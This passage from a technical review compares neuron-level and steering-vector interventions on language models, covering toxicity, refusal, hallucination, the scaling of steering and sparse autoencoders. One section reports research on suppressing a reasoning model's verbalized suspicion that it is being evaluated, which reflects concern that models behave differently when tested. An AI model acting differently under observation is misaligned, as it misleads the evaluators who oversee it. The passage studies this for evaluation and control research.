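For example, two neurons might have equal gradients, g = (1, 1), but damped costs of 1 and 4, with a budget of 0.1. Then S = 1 + ¼ = 1.25, and the square root is √(0.2/1.25) = 0.4. The first neuron changes by 0.4 × 1/1 = 0.4 and the second by 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1, so their factors are 1.4 and 1.1. The table compares this with two simpler ways of using the same budget.

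| Method | Change to neuron 1 | Change to neuron 2 | Benefit | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CANS | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Neuron 1 only | 0.447 | 0 | 0.447 | 0.1 |
| Same change to both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.1 |

The expensive neuron still gets a small change, because the first bit of any change is so cheap.

With real models, the formula sometimes gives factors far outside the range where its approximations hold. At the largest budgets, some factors for Qwen3-4B differed from 1 by more than 20 for safety and more than 40 for toxicity. A negative factor would also reverse the sign of the neuron's output. For safety and toxicity, Wu and colleagues clipped every factor to between 0.25 and 1.75, which affected at most 0.35% of neurons and can only lower the predicted damage to other abilities. They left the factors for hallucination unclipped.

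The last step folds the factors into the neurons' output vectors, so the model runs exactly as fast as before.

### Results on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters

Wu and colleagues tested CANS on Qwen3-4B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured safety on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, where an attack succeeds if the model complies. For toxicity, the model continued each of 600 prompts 25 times, and a prompt counted as toxic if any continuation was toxic. Each table cell gives the rate of unwanted behaviour, followed in brackets by the average score on MMLU, BBH and IFEval. The table shows each steering method at the setting that reduced the behaviour most. "Equal scaling" ranks neurons by gⱼ and changes the top 8,000 (1,000 for hallucination) by the same amount, ignoring any damage to other abilities.

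| Behaviour and model | Unmodified | CANS | Equal scaling | H-neuron method | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success, Qwen3-4B | 15.50% (74.5) | 1.75% (73.4) | 1.50% (71.6) | 16.75% (74.3) | 8.00% (74.1) |
| Attack success, Llama-3-8B | 14.00% (68.9) | 1.00% (65.3) | 1.25% (60.3) | 8.25% (63.6) | 2.75% (65.1) |
| Toxic prompts, Qwen3-4B | 19.17% (74.5) | 1.00% (75.0) | 4.33% (72.8) | 16.83% (75.3) | 4.50% (73.9) |
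| Toxic prompts, Llama-2-7B | 37.33% (36.5) | 16.50% (37.9) | 17.00% (36.2) | 32.33% (34.9) | 17.83% (34.6) |
| False answers, Qwen3-4B | 32.50% (74.8) | 29.75% (74.9) | 30.00% (74.4) | 28.50% (74.1) | 28.75% (73.5) |
| False answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.75% (73.1) | 0.75% (73.0) | 3.25% (68.8) | 0.25% (55.7) | 12.00% (71.5) |

The most striking result is on Llama-3.1-8B, where CANS removed almost as many false answers as zeroing the H-neurons did, and the ability score fell by 0.06 points, or about one question out of 1,651. Improving safety reduced ability more, by 1.1 points on Qwen3-4B and 3.6 on Llama-3-8B. Equal scaling lost 8.6 points on Llama-3-8B for about the same gain in safety, which is good evidence that treating neurons individually helps. This comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the Fisher cost, because CANS also differs in changing every neuron instead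 of a chosen few.

Two other baselines did much worse. AurA, a method for weakening neurons linked to toxicity, reached 0% attack success on both models when adapted to safety, but ability scores fell below 14%. Contrastive activation addition, the steering-vector method from the first section, left attack success on Llama-3-8B slightly above its original level and lowered the model's ability score by 8.6 points.

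The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker. The team stopped each fine-tuning run after at most 30 passes through the data, or earlier if the ability score or the unwanted behaviour fell below the level CANS had reached. Longer training might have suppressed the behaviour further but also reduced ability.

The behaviour scores also leave out some things an engineer would want to know. The HarmBench requests were direct, without the disguises that attackers use to get round refusals. None of the three ability benchmarks tests whether the model now refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. On TruthfulQA, the team counted false answers but not how informative the true ones were, and one of the "true" responses used to steer the model was "I don't know". The drop in false answers on Llama-3.1-8B may therefore reflect more caution as much as more accuracy, which would fit the earlier finding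 that adjusting hallucination neurons doesn't correct a model's facts.

No method reduced hallucination much on Qwen3-4B, and a larger budget didn't always help. Wu and colleagues suggest that marking a single span of text gives too little guidance for a behaviour that depends so heavily on what the model knows.

These results do not show what happens as models grow. The largest model has 8 billion parameters, and the team did not test the same behaviour at two sizes within one family. The method should be practical for larger models, because one backward pass covers all neurons and the amount of stored data grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. It is unknown whether the interactions the method neglects would stay harmless in a model with several million neurons.

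### From 0.1% to 1% of a model's neurons

CANS relies on small changes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, measured the effects of setting more and more neurons to zero. They were trying to remove an ability, such as writing code, so any change in other abilities was a side effect.

Wang and colleagues score a neuron by the part of its contribution that points in the same direction as its layer's whole output. In the toy layer, the output was (4, 4) and the neurons contributed (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 1). Their scores are 1.41, 2.12 and 2.12, which add up to 5.66, the length of the output. Wang and colleagues computed the scores on every token that Qwen3-4B wrote while solving 378 Python problems from a benchmark named MBPP+. They ranked neurons by a cautious estimate of the average score, which favours a steady contributor over one that fires strongly on a few tokens. Then they excluded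 any neuron that also ranked highly on Wikipedia text, and zeroed the same share of neurons in every layer. They did not use HumanEval+, a second set of Python problems, in the selection.

| Share zeroed | Neurons zeroed | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 83.5% | 82.3% |
| 0.10% | about 350 | 82.9% | 75.9% |
| 0.25% | about 880 | 75.6% | 64.3% |
| 0.50% | about 1,750 | 40.2% | 59.3% |
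| 0.75% | about 2,600 | 23.2% | 33.9% |
| 1.00% | about 3,500 | 1.2% | 3.2% |

Changing the first 350 neurons lowered the HumanEval+ score by only 0.6 points, but changing ten times as many lowered it by 82, compared with the roughly 6 points a linear trend would predict. The same could happen to an ability that an engineer wants to keep, so seeing little damage after changing a few neurons is poor evidence that changing more is safe.

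The 1% dose mostly preserved other abilities. Accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, rose from 81.4% to 82.4%. Accuracy in mathematics, however, fell from 94.4% to 85.4% on MATH-500 and from 87.3% to 75.1% on AMC, a set of competition problems.

Excluding neurons that also rank highly on Wikipedia text from the set to be zeroed greatly reduced the damage to Qwen3-4B. The damage was measured by perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is higher when a model predicts the next token less well. Zeroing five neurons per layer without this filter made perplexity more than eight times as high, while zeroing about 97 per layer with it raised perplexity by under 3%. This test slightly overstates the filter's benefit because the same kind of text was used for filtering and testing, but the general-knowledge scores also favour the filter. Like the Fisher cost in CANS, the filter checks what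 a neuron does on ordinary text before the neuron is changed.

Wang and colleagues also removed mathematical ability from three models by zeroing 1% of neurons per layer in Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and 50 neurons per layer (0.35%) in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | MMLU-Redux | GPQA (hard science) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.4 → 29.0% | 87.3 → 11.9% | 81.4 → 77.8% | 45.5 → 40.4% |
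| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 → 8.8% | 24.6 → 2.2% | 72.9 → 69.9% | 29.8 → 24.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 86.4 → 56.8% | 79.9 → 14.2% | 84.7 → 82.7% | 48.6 → 39.8% |

So selective suppression still works at 32 billion parameters. Zeroing the same number of neurons that consistently opposed their layer's output did not lower the largest model's score on either mathematics test, so the choice of neurons matters there too. Selectively suppressing the same share of neurons cut the larger model's MATH-500 performance by a smaller proportion, but its AMC performance by nearly as much. Side effects were smaller on general knowledge and larger on science, whose test has only 198 questions, many needing calculation. With only three models, each from a different family, these differences don't establish a trend.

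Changing a much narrower behaviour took far fewer neurons. A comprehension is Python's compact notation for building a list in one line. Zeroing ten neurons per layer cut the number of MBPP+ solutions that contained a comprehension from 55 to 16. Wang and colleagues say that the code still largely worked, but they counted correct answers only among solutions that still used a comprehension. One of their examples is a function that should square every number in a list but returns `[num**2]`, with the loop missing. The count excludes this error because `[num**2]` is not a comprehension. Zeroing the neurons did change the coding style, but how much it harmed the model's ability to write correct code is unknown.

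### Preference training changes almost every neuron

Companies can already suppress bad behaviour by training a model further. One such method, direct preference optimization (DPO), shows a model pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Andrew Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024 that DPO reduces toxicity by quieting a few toxic neurons. If that were right, an engineer could skip the training and quiet those neurons directly.

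Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They trained a simple classifier to find the direction that represents toxicity in the residual stream, then picked the 256 neurons whose output vectors aligned most closely with it. In the pre-DPO model, they set these neurons to their average post-DPO activations and changed nothing else. If the explanation were complete, this would reduce toxicity as much as DPO did. The scores below come from an automatic toxicity classifier and range from 0 to 1.

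| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Share of the drop from 256 toxic neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |

Toxic neurons account for at most a quarter of the effect. Their share is largest in the smallest model, second largest in the 7-billion-parameter model and smallest in the 2-billion-parameter model, so model size does not obviously explain the differences.

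The rest of the effect comes from small shifts in nearly all neurons. After DPO, 52% to 58% of neurons pushed less towards toxicity, and most of the others pushed slightly more. Those that pushed less include neurons whose output vectors point away from toxicity, which DPO tends to strengthen. When Yang and colleagues copied the new activations of only the neurons that pushed less, toxicity fell about as far as with DPO in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and further in the other two models.

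Any method that penalises change will tend to spread it across many neurons, for the same reason that CANS makes only a small change to its heavily penalised neuron. Suppose 100 neurons each have a gradient of 1 and a penalty weight of 1, and the goal is a total benefit of 1. Changing one neuron by 1 gives a penalty of ½ × 1² = 0.5. Changing all 100 by 0.01 gives ½ × 100 × 0.01² = 0.005, a hundred times less. Yang and colleagues also think that the penalty in DPO probably explains the scattered shifts. These shifts therefore don't establish that toxicity is too spread out for neuron-level control. Their experiment shows how the training changes the model, but it moves the toxic neurons only as far as DPO did and doesn't measure what zeroing or reversing them could achieve. It is therefore compatible with results like the one by Geva and colleagues, who nearly halved GPT-2's toxicity with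 ten neurons.

Yang and colleagues then imitated DPO by changing the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, weakening the push towards toxicity or strengthening the push away from it. In Llama-3.1-8B, toxicity fell to 0.241, the same level as after DPO. The model's predictions on Wikipedia text hardly got worse, whereas DPO had made them noticeably worse. But its score for word overlap with Wikipedia sentences dropped from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO. Small changes to many neurons can therefore have side effects too, and the team didn't test abilities such as reasoning.

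### Suspicion and refusal in a 32-billion-parameter model

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some write that a request looks like a test. Evaluators would like to suppress this, since a model that behaves well only when it treats a request as a test gives misleading results. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to suppress it in QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model with 1.77 million neurons. They also checked whether this changed the model's refusal of harmful requests.

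They compared each neuron's activations in sentences that expressed the suspicion with its activations in the rest of the same reasoning, and ranked neurons by the size of this difference relative to their usual variation. Then they fixed the top-ranked neurons at their average activation in the rest of the reasoning. They also tried a steering vector that pushes the model to behave as if real users were talking to it. AgentHarm contains harmful tasks that involve using software tools, and SorryBench contains harmful requests.

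| Benchmark | Intervention | Reasoning mentions a test | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentHarm | None | 14.0% | 31.0% |
| AgentHarm | 10,000 neurons | 1.5% | 22.3% |
| AgentHarm | Steering vector | 11.0% | 23.1% |
| SorryBench | None | 9.2% | 59.4% |
| SorryBench | 20,000 neurons | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| SorryBench | Steering vector | 3.5% | 51.7% |

Changing the neurons gave much better control than the steering vector, which removed less of the model's suspicion that it was being tested and reduced refusals by about as much. But changing the neurons still lowered refusals by about 9 percentage points on both benchmarks. The size of the intervention also mattered here, as changing only 1,000 neurons, or 0.06% of the total, sharply reduced mentions of a test and hardly affected refusals. On a third benchmark, full of hints that the model was under evaluation, changing the same 1,000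 neurons cut the rate of suspicion from 18.7% to 2.7%.

The side effect would not have shown up in standard ability tests. With 30,000 neurons fixed, scores on science questions, mathematics and instruction-following stayed within about 1.5 points of the original. Each score comes from about 100 questions and two runs, so small losses could have gone unnoticed. The results fit Cammarata's account, in which side effects fall on behaviours closely related to the target, though a few benchmarks cannot rule out damage elsewhere.

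A model might refuse less because it no longer suspects it is being tested. Feng and colleagues therefore looked at questions where the model never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. Refusals still fell from 56.5% to 46.4% when they intervened on 30,000 neurons, but only to 54.5% when they intervened on the same number of random neurons. They estimate that the loss of remarks about being tested explains only 4–10% of the overall drop in refusals.

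A repeat of the intervention added back whatever it had removed along the direction that represents refusal, to test how much of the drop in refusals came from the neurons' own output. On SorryBench, intervening on 10,000 neurons had lowered refusals from 59.7% to 54.0%, and the correction raised them to 57.3%. Across several doses, it recovered about half of the loss, with wide margins of error, and on AgentHarm the suspicion stayed suppressed. The rest of the loss may come from suspicion that the model doesn't put into words, or from other changes inside it.

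Most of the selected neurons have little direct connection to refusal. Only 111 of the 30,000 had output vectors that pointed strongly along or against the refusal direction, although that is four times as many as among random neurons. An engineer could try leaving those 111 alone and changing the rest, but Feng and colleagues did not test this.

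## Other interventions repeated on models of different sizes

Apart from the work on hallucination neurons, few of these experiments compare two sizes of the same model family. But *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) tested AurA, an older method for reducing toxicity, on seven models with 1.5 to 40 billion parameters, including two sizes each of Falcon and MPT.

### AurA from 1.5 to 40 billion parameters

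AurA treats every neuron as a toxicity detector. Suau and colleagues ran 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless Wikipedia comments through a model and recorded each neuron's highest response to each comment. These responses give each neuron an AUROC for telling toxic comments from harmless ones. AurA then multiplies the response of every neuron that scores above chance (0.5) by

α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.6 keeps 80% of its response, one with 0.9 keeps 20%, and a perfect detector falls silent. (The method acts on the outputs of all linear layers outside attention, a broader group than the hidden units called neurons here.)

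About half of the neurons unrelated to toxicity will score above 0.5 by chance. With 2,500 comments this has little effect, because their scores typically deviate from 0.5 by about 0.014, and the neurons above 0.5 lose only about 2% of their response on average.

The method weakens neurons rather than zeroing them because zeroing failed. In MPT-7B, zeroing more than 2,000 of the neurons that best detected toxicity raised perplexity and started to raise toxicity too, while halving up to about 4,000 of them reduced toxicity with little damage. Weakening random neurons raised perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged, so the choice of neurons mattered.

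The toxicity scores below come from an automatic classifier that rated continuations of 5,000 prompts. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text. Lower is better for both toxicity and perplexity.

| Model | Toxicity | Reduction | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | 0.382 → 0.289 | 24% | 29.07 → 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 → 0.180 | 53% | 9.00 → 9.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 → 0.243 | 38% | 7.39 → 7.63 |
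| MPT-7B | 0.333 → 0.187 | 44% | 5.98 → 6.32 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 → 0.240 | 39% | 5.72 → 5.98 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.379 → 0.218 | 42% | 5.98 → 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 → 0.173 | 54% | 6.24 → 6.96 |

Toxicity fell by a smaller percentage in Falcon-40B than in Falcon-7B, and in MPT-30B than in MPT-7B. However, MPT-30B started out more toxic than MPT-7B, and its score fell slightly more in absolute terms (0.152 against 0.146). The intervention also did less damage to the larger models, with perplexity rising by 3.2% in Falcon-40B against 5.8% in Falcon-7B, and by 4.5% in MPT-30B against 5.7% in MPT-7B.

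AurA may have changed the larger models less. It has no strength setting, so if a larger model's neurons are individually worse at detecting toxicity, the formula weakens them less. Weakening them more might have brought Falcon-40B's toxicity down to Falcon-7B's level with similar side effects. Without that test, the results show that AurA still works at 40 billion parameters, but not that toxicity becomes harder to control in larger models.

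The design of the MLP block may matter more than size. Suau and colleagues also zeroed the best detectors, choosing for each model the number that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by less than 2 points. This cut toxicity by 2–13% in the five models with ungated neurons, but by 65% in Llama 2 and 73% in Mistral, which have gated neurons. Those two also differ from the others in their training, so gating is only a likely explanation.

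Later methods moved away from ranking neurons by how well they detect a behaviour. CANS instead estimates each neuron's effect on the behaviour. When Wu and colleagues used both CANS and AurA for safety, CANS preserved far more of the models' other abilities. Other researchers have reported that suppressing fewer than 0.1% of neuron activations strongly changes refusal in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

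### Steering vectors get weaker in one family and stronger in another

Steering vectors act on the residual stream instead of on neurons, but they have some of the same problems in large models, and researchers have compared them across more model sizes.

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that they get weaker. The team gave the chat versions of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, harmful requests followed by two possible answers, a refusal and a compliant one. It added a refusal vector at one layer at a time and measured the change in the probability of choosing the refusal. For the most effective layer in a model with x billion parameters, the team summarises the effect as

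y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

The formula gives a change in probability of about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Almost all of the decline happens between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a further fivefold increase in size makes hardly any difference. The formula has three adjustable constants and the team had only three models, so it would fit almost any decline that levels off. It isn't reliable for other sizes. For a model with one billion parameters it gives a change of 1.66, but a probability can't change by more than 1.

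In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found the opposite trend in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The test covered 23 concepts, each with two possible one-word answers. Billa used the average difference between the two kinds of prompt to push prompts with one answer towards the other. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9, and the average gain in the target word's probability rose from 1.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The number of steerable concepts levelled off after 2.8 billion parameters.

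Part of this increase may come from how well the models have learned the concepts. Billa applied the output layer to the residual stream at earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens, to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. Steering could change the same concepts that the logit lens could read. On prompts that Gemma-2-2B answered wrongly, the logit lens found the right word at most 17% of the time. A small Pythia model may therefore be hard to steer towards an answer because it has barely learned the concept. This explanation has little bearing on insults, which even small models produce fluently.

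The choice of concept also mattered much more than model size. In Llama-8B, steering raised the probability of the target word by 77 percentage points for continents, but typically by less than one point for concepts related to odd and even numbers. Measurements on Gemma-2-2B predicted quite accurately which concepts would be steerable in Llama-8B (a rank correlation of 0.88), so engineers could use a smaller model to screen concepts for a larger one.

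Daniel Beaglehole and colleagues make the broadest claim that size helps. They tried to steer models towards 512 fears, moods, places, personas and kinds of expertise, and observed that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", as quoted in UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. They added vectors at nearly every layer, whereas Ali and colleagues used one layer at a time. Their scoring was also more lenient. GPT-4o judged whether the model's answers to five questions fitted the concept, and only the best result from several steering strengths counted for each question.

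### A better vector changes the ranking

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, used the same 512 concepts to show that steering depends heavily on how researchers extract a vector. To find a vector for fear of marriage, for example, they began half of their prompts with an instruction to speak as someone afraid of marriage. An algorithm then looked for a direction that separated the two halves.

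Beaglehole's team always read the residual stream at the same formatting token near the end of the prompt, and steering worked for 49.3% of concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. In the same model, Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose, at each layer, the token that attended most to the instruction, which raised the success rate to 78.2%. They then replaced the yes/no label on each prompt with a graded one, based on how strongly the chosen token attended to the instruction, and the rate rose to 94.8%. For fears alone, switching from one fixed formatting token to another raised the rate from 10% to 75%.

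They also tested two 70-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Yes/no labels | Graded labels | Graded labels, three times the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.2% | 94.8% | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.0% | 72.5% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.7% | 83.0% | 85.9% |

With yes/no labels, one of the larger models does better than the small one and the other does worse. With graded labels, the small model does better than both, even when the larger ones get three times the data. This is strong evidence that success on this benchmark is not a fixed property of a model. It is weak evidence that large models are harder to steer, because someone may find a better extraction method for the 70-billion-parameter models, as happened with the small one.

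The two large models have the same size and architecture, yet their scores differ by 8 points with yes/no labels and by 10 points in the other direction with graded labels. Differences in training must be enough to cause gaps like these, so a ten-point gap between a small and a large model from the same company may have nothing to do with size. The Pythia results are better evidence about the effect of size, because EleutherAI trained the whole family on the same data.

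### Equal doses and equal starting points

A steering vector's effect depends on its length relative to the residual stream. Adding a vector of length 5 changes a stream of length 50 by 10%, but a stream of length 500 by only 1%. Davarmanesh and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 and then multiplied it by a strength. They generally chose each model's range of strengths so that the weakest was just enough to change the answer and the strongest made it incoherent.

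| Model | Strengths with graded labels |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 to 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.44 to 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6 to 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15 to 21 |

Qwen2.5-32B needed about 35 times the steering strength of Llama-3.3-70B. At a strength of 0.5, the Qwen model would seem impossible to steer, while at 15 the Llama model would produce gibberish. Within the Qwen family, the larger model needed more than twice as much strength as the smaller one.

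Ali and colleagues set their vector's length from the average difference between refusing and complying, and did not tune it for each model. In the largest Llama 2, they added the vector at only one of 80 layers, and it may have been weaker relative to the residual stream than in smaller models. They suggest trying stronger vectors, or several layers at once, in larger models. Until someone tests this, the decline could be due to a weaker intervention.

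Scaling a neuron avoids this problem, because halving an activation is the same relative change in any model. But the experimenter still has to decide how many neurons to scale. Scaling the same number in every model makes the large one look resistant if the behaviour has spread over more neurons, while scaling the same share can make it look fragile if the behaviour has not spread. The hallucination experiments changed a smaller share of neurons in larger models, and the effect there was weaker. AurA changes every neuron that scores above chance, so neither the number nor the share is fixed.

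Models also differ in how often they show a behaviour before any intervention, so an equally strong intervention can change them by different amounts. Suppose an intervention multiplies the odds of refusal by 2.7. A model that refuses half the time will then refuse 73% of the time, a gain of 23 percentage points, while one that already refuses 95% of the time will rise to 98%, a gain of only 3 points. At all three sizes that Ali and colleagues tested, their vector was better at reducing refusals than at increasing them. They suspect that safety training had already brought the models close to the maximum. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same limit for models steered by prompts. One small Microsoft model scored so close to one end of the scale for openness that it had almost no room to move further in that direction.

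Reporting changes in odds as well as percentage points would reveal some of these differences. AurA reduced the odds of a toxic score by nearly the same proportion in the two MPT models, 54% in the smaller and 51% in the larger, if the scores are treated as probabilities.

### Compensation in later layers

An intervention could have less effect in a larger model even when doses and starting points are equal. Ali and colleagues suspect that a steering vector's effect shrinks when more computation follows it. They did not test this, but research on self-repair gives some reason to take the idea seriously.

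McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) removed one attention layer from a language model and found that another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024) found similar compensation after removing individual attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside an attention layer. This happened in several model families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, and it sometimes more than made up for the removed head.

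Rushing and Nanda found two causes. The first is the normalisation of the residual stream before the output layer. Suppose a toy stream is (3, 4), and both entries favour the same word. Its length is 5, so normalising it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), a total push of 1.4 towards that word. If an experimenter removes the 3, the stream becomes (0, 4), which normalises to (0, 1). The push falls by 0.4 instead of 0.6 because normalisation has raised the remaining entry from 0.8 to 1. The second cause is a small set of neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output and cancel less when the head is removed.

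Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such compensation is no repair at all. In their account, later units act as counterweights whether or not anyone has damaged the model. The response E of a later unit follows a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the dose of the signal, γ is a fixed slope, and "own" is the part of the response that doesn't depend on the dose. For example, a neuron might push towards an answer by 10 while a later counterweight takes back 30% of that, leaving 7. Zeroing the neuron removes the push of 10 but also the counterweight's 3, so the net loss is 7. Halving the neuron gives a net loss of 3.5.

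Ahmad and colleagues tested this on a task about whether statements are true, in one model each from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The line fitted 68 of the 81 later directions they examined, and MLP neurons were among the components that followed it. If this holds more widely, compensation is much less of a threat to neuron-level control, because an engineer could measure the net effect of a small change and use it to calculate how large a change is needed.

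None of this shows that larger models compensate more. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair at several model sizes, but that doesn't mean it grows with size, and they removed attention heads rather than neurons. Ahmad and colleagues compared model families rather than sizes. Larger models usually have more layers, and so more room for units that counteract the signal, but those layers could also contain units that reinforce it, which the same formula allows.

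### Other routes to the same output

An intervention can also fail because the model has another way to produce the behaviour. *TraceRouter* (2026) compares silencing the neurons where harmful content seems to originate with blocking the paths that carry it through later layers. Blocking the paths worked better in all three architectures tested. The paper concludes that harmful content depends on circuits that span layers, so a model can still produce it after losing a few neurons.

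Path-level suppression may have an advantage over silencing neurons partly because it closes off alternative routes. A silenced neuron sends nothing to later layers, so blocking its paths as well can only help if other neurons feed the same paths. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* identified close substitutes for most of its selected neurons, and these would feed the same paths. But path-level suppression also changes more of the model, and larger changes often have larger effects. Comparing the two methods at equal levels of side effects would show how much of the advantage comes from closing off alternative routes.

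The comparison is between different architectures, so it is only an inference that larger models have more alternative routes. This inference is reasonable if a larger model learns the same behaviour in more contexts. Recursive generalization also predicts more routes for broad behaviours, as coarse neurons split.

### Corrections in the middle of an answer

Some models stop partway through an off-topic answer and start again. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models 38 how-to questions while using SAE latents to steer them towards unrelated subjects. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray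 reference to a law of optics.

The team adjusted the steering strength for each latent so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. This handles unequal doses better than most of the studies above. The team then used a judge model to detect explicit restarts. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of cases. The rate was below 1% in Llama-3.1-8B and in Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

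This experiment varied size, but McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate its effect from those of architecture and training. The rate in the Gemma models stayed below 1% despite a thirteenfold increase in parameters, which gives little support to size as the explanation. The team also steered Llama-3.3-70B at 41% of its depth and the other four models at 48–62%, which left the largest model proportionally more layers in which to recover.

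A variation on the experiment gives better evidence for an effect of size. When the team added an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off-topic, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of its answers, up from 7.4%, counting restarts that didn't help. The instruction had more effect in larger models. It's unclear whether larger models are better at noticing their errors or just better at following the instruction.

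The model seems to correct itself largely in response to the text it has already written. When the team gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. If the text is the main trigger, changing neurons could prompt corrections whenever it produces text that is visibly out of place. A change that makes a model less toxic probably wouldn't, because a polite answer gives the model nothing to correct. Amplifying neurons to force an unusual behaviour is more likely to prompt corrections.

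The steered model stayed on topic better after correcting itself than when the team supplied an on-topic opening of the same length, so the text alone doesn't fully explain why it stayed on topic. Zeroing 26 latents linked to self-correction cut successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that engineers should prepare for steering to fail, because a model released in December 2024 can already recover from being steered. A 3.8% recovery rate in one model is weak evidence for that forecast, although the rate counts only recoveries that the model announces. The post also asks for experiments on larger models, which would be most useful if they steered several sizes of one model family at the same relative depth and also counted unannounced recoveries.

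## Learned dictionaries and how they scale

McKenzie and colleagues steered their models with the latents of sparse autoencoders, a type of learned dictionary. If a dictionary gives every feature its own entry, even when individual neurons represent many features, it could make large models easier to control. But each model needs a new dictionary, and training one is harder for larger models.

Anthropic first tried to train language models without superposition, but *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could fire at a time. A toy model with a single on/off neuron shows why. Suppose there are four equally common features, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly, but the other three tokens are equally likely whenever the neuron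 is off, so the average loss is ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, two tokens are equally likely whether it is on or off, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two unrelated features, because it gives better predictions. The team then trained a second network to separate the language model's features, without changing the language model itself.

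### Encoder, code and decoder

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of strengths, one for each latent, and most of them are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds x from the few that are not. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the encoder and decoder compute

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

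where fᵢ is the strength of latent i, eᵢ is its encoder vector, dᵢ is its direction, and bᵢ and b are constants. The second formula has the same form as the sum over neurons in an MLP layer, with strengths in place of activations and directions in place of output vectors. Training minimises

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + … + f_F|d_F|)

averaged over many tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Multiplying each strength by the length of its direction stops the SAE from evading the penalty with tiny strengths and very long directions.

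Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Both 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃ rebuild x exactly, but their strengths add up to 7 and 5, so the penalty is smaller when latent 3 is used alone. The penalty also makes latent 3's strength a little too low. If λ is 0.4 and latent 3 has strength f, the loss is (5 − f)² + 0.4f, which is smallest at f = 4.8 instead of the 5 needed to rebuild x exactly. Templeton and colleagues believe that this shrinkage significantly harms SAEs. Later designs reduce the problem by separating whether a latent is active from how strong it is, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2*. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest latents and zeroes the rest, while a JumpReLU SAE zeroes every latent below a learned threshold.

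### Clamping one latent

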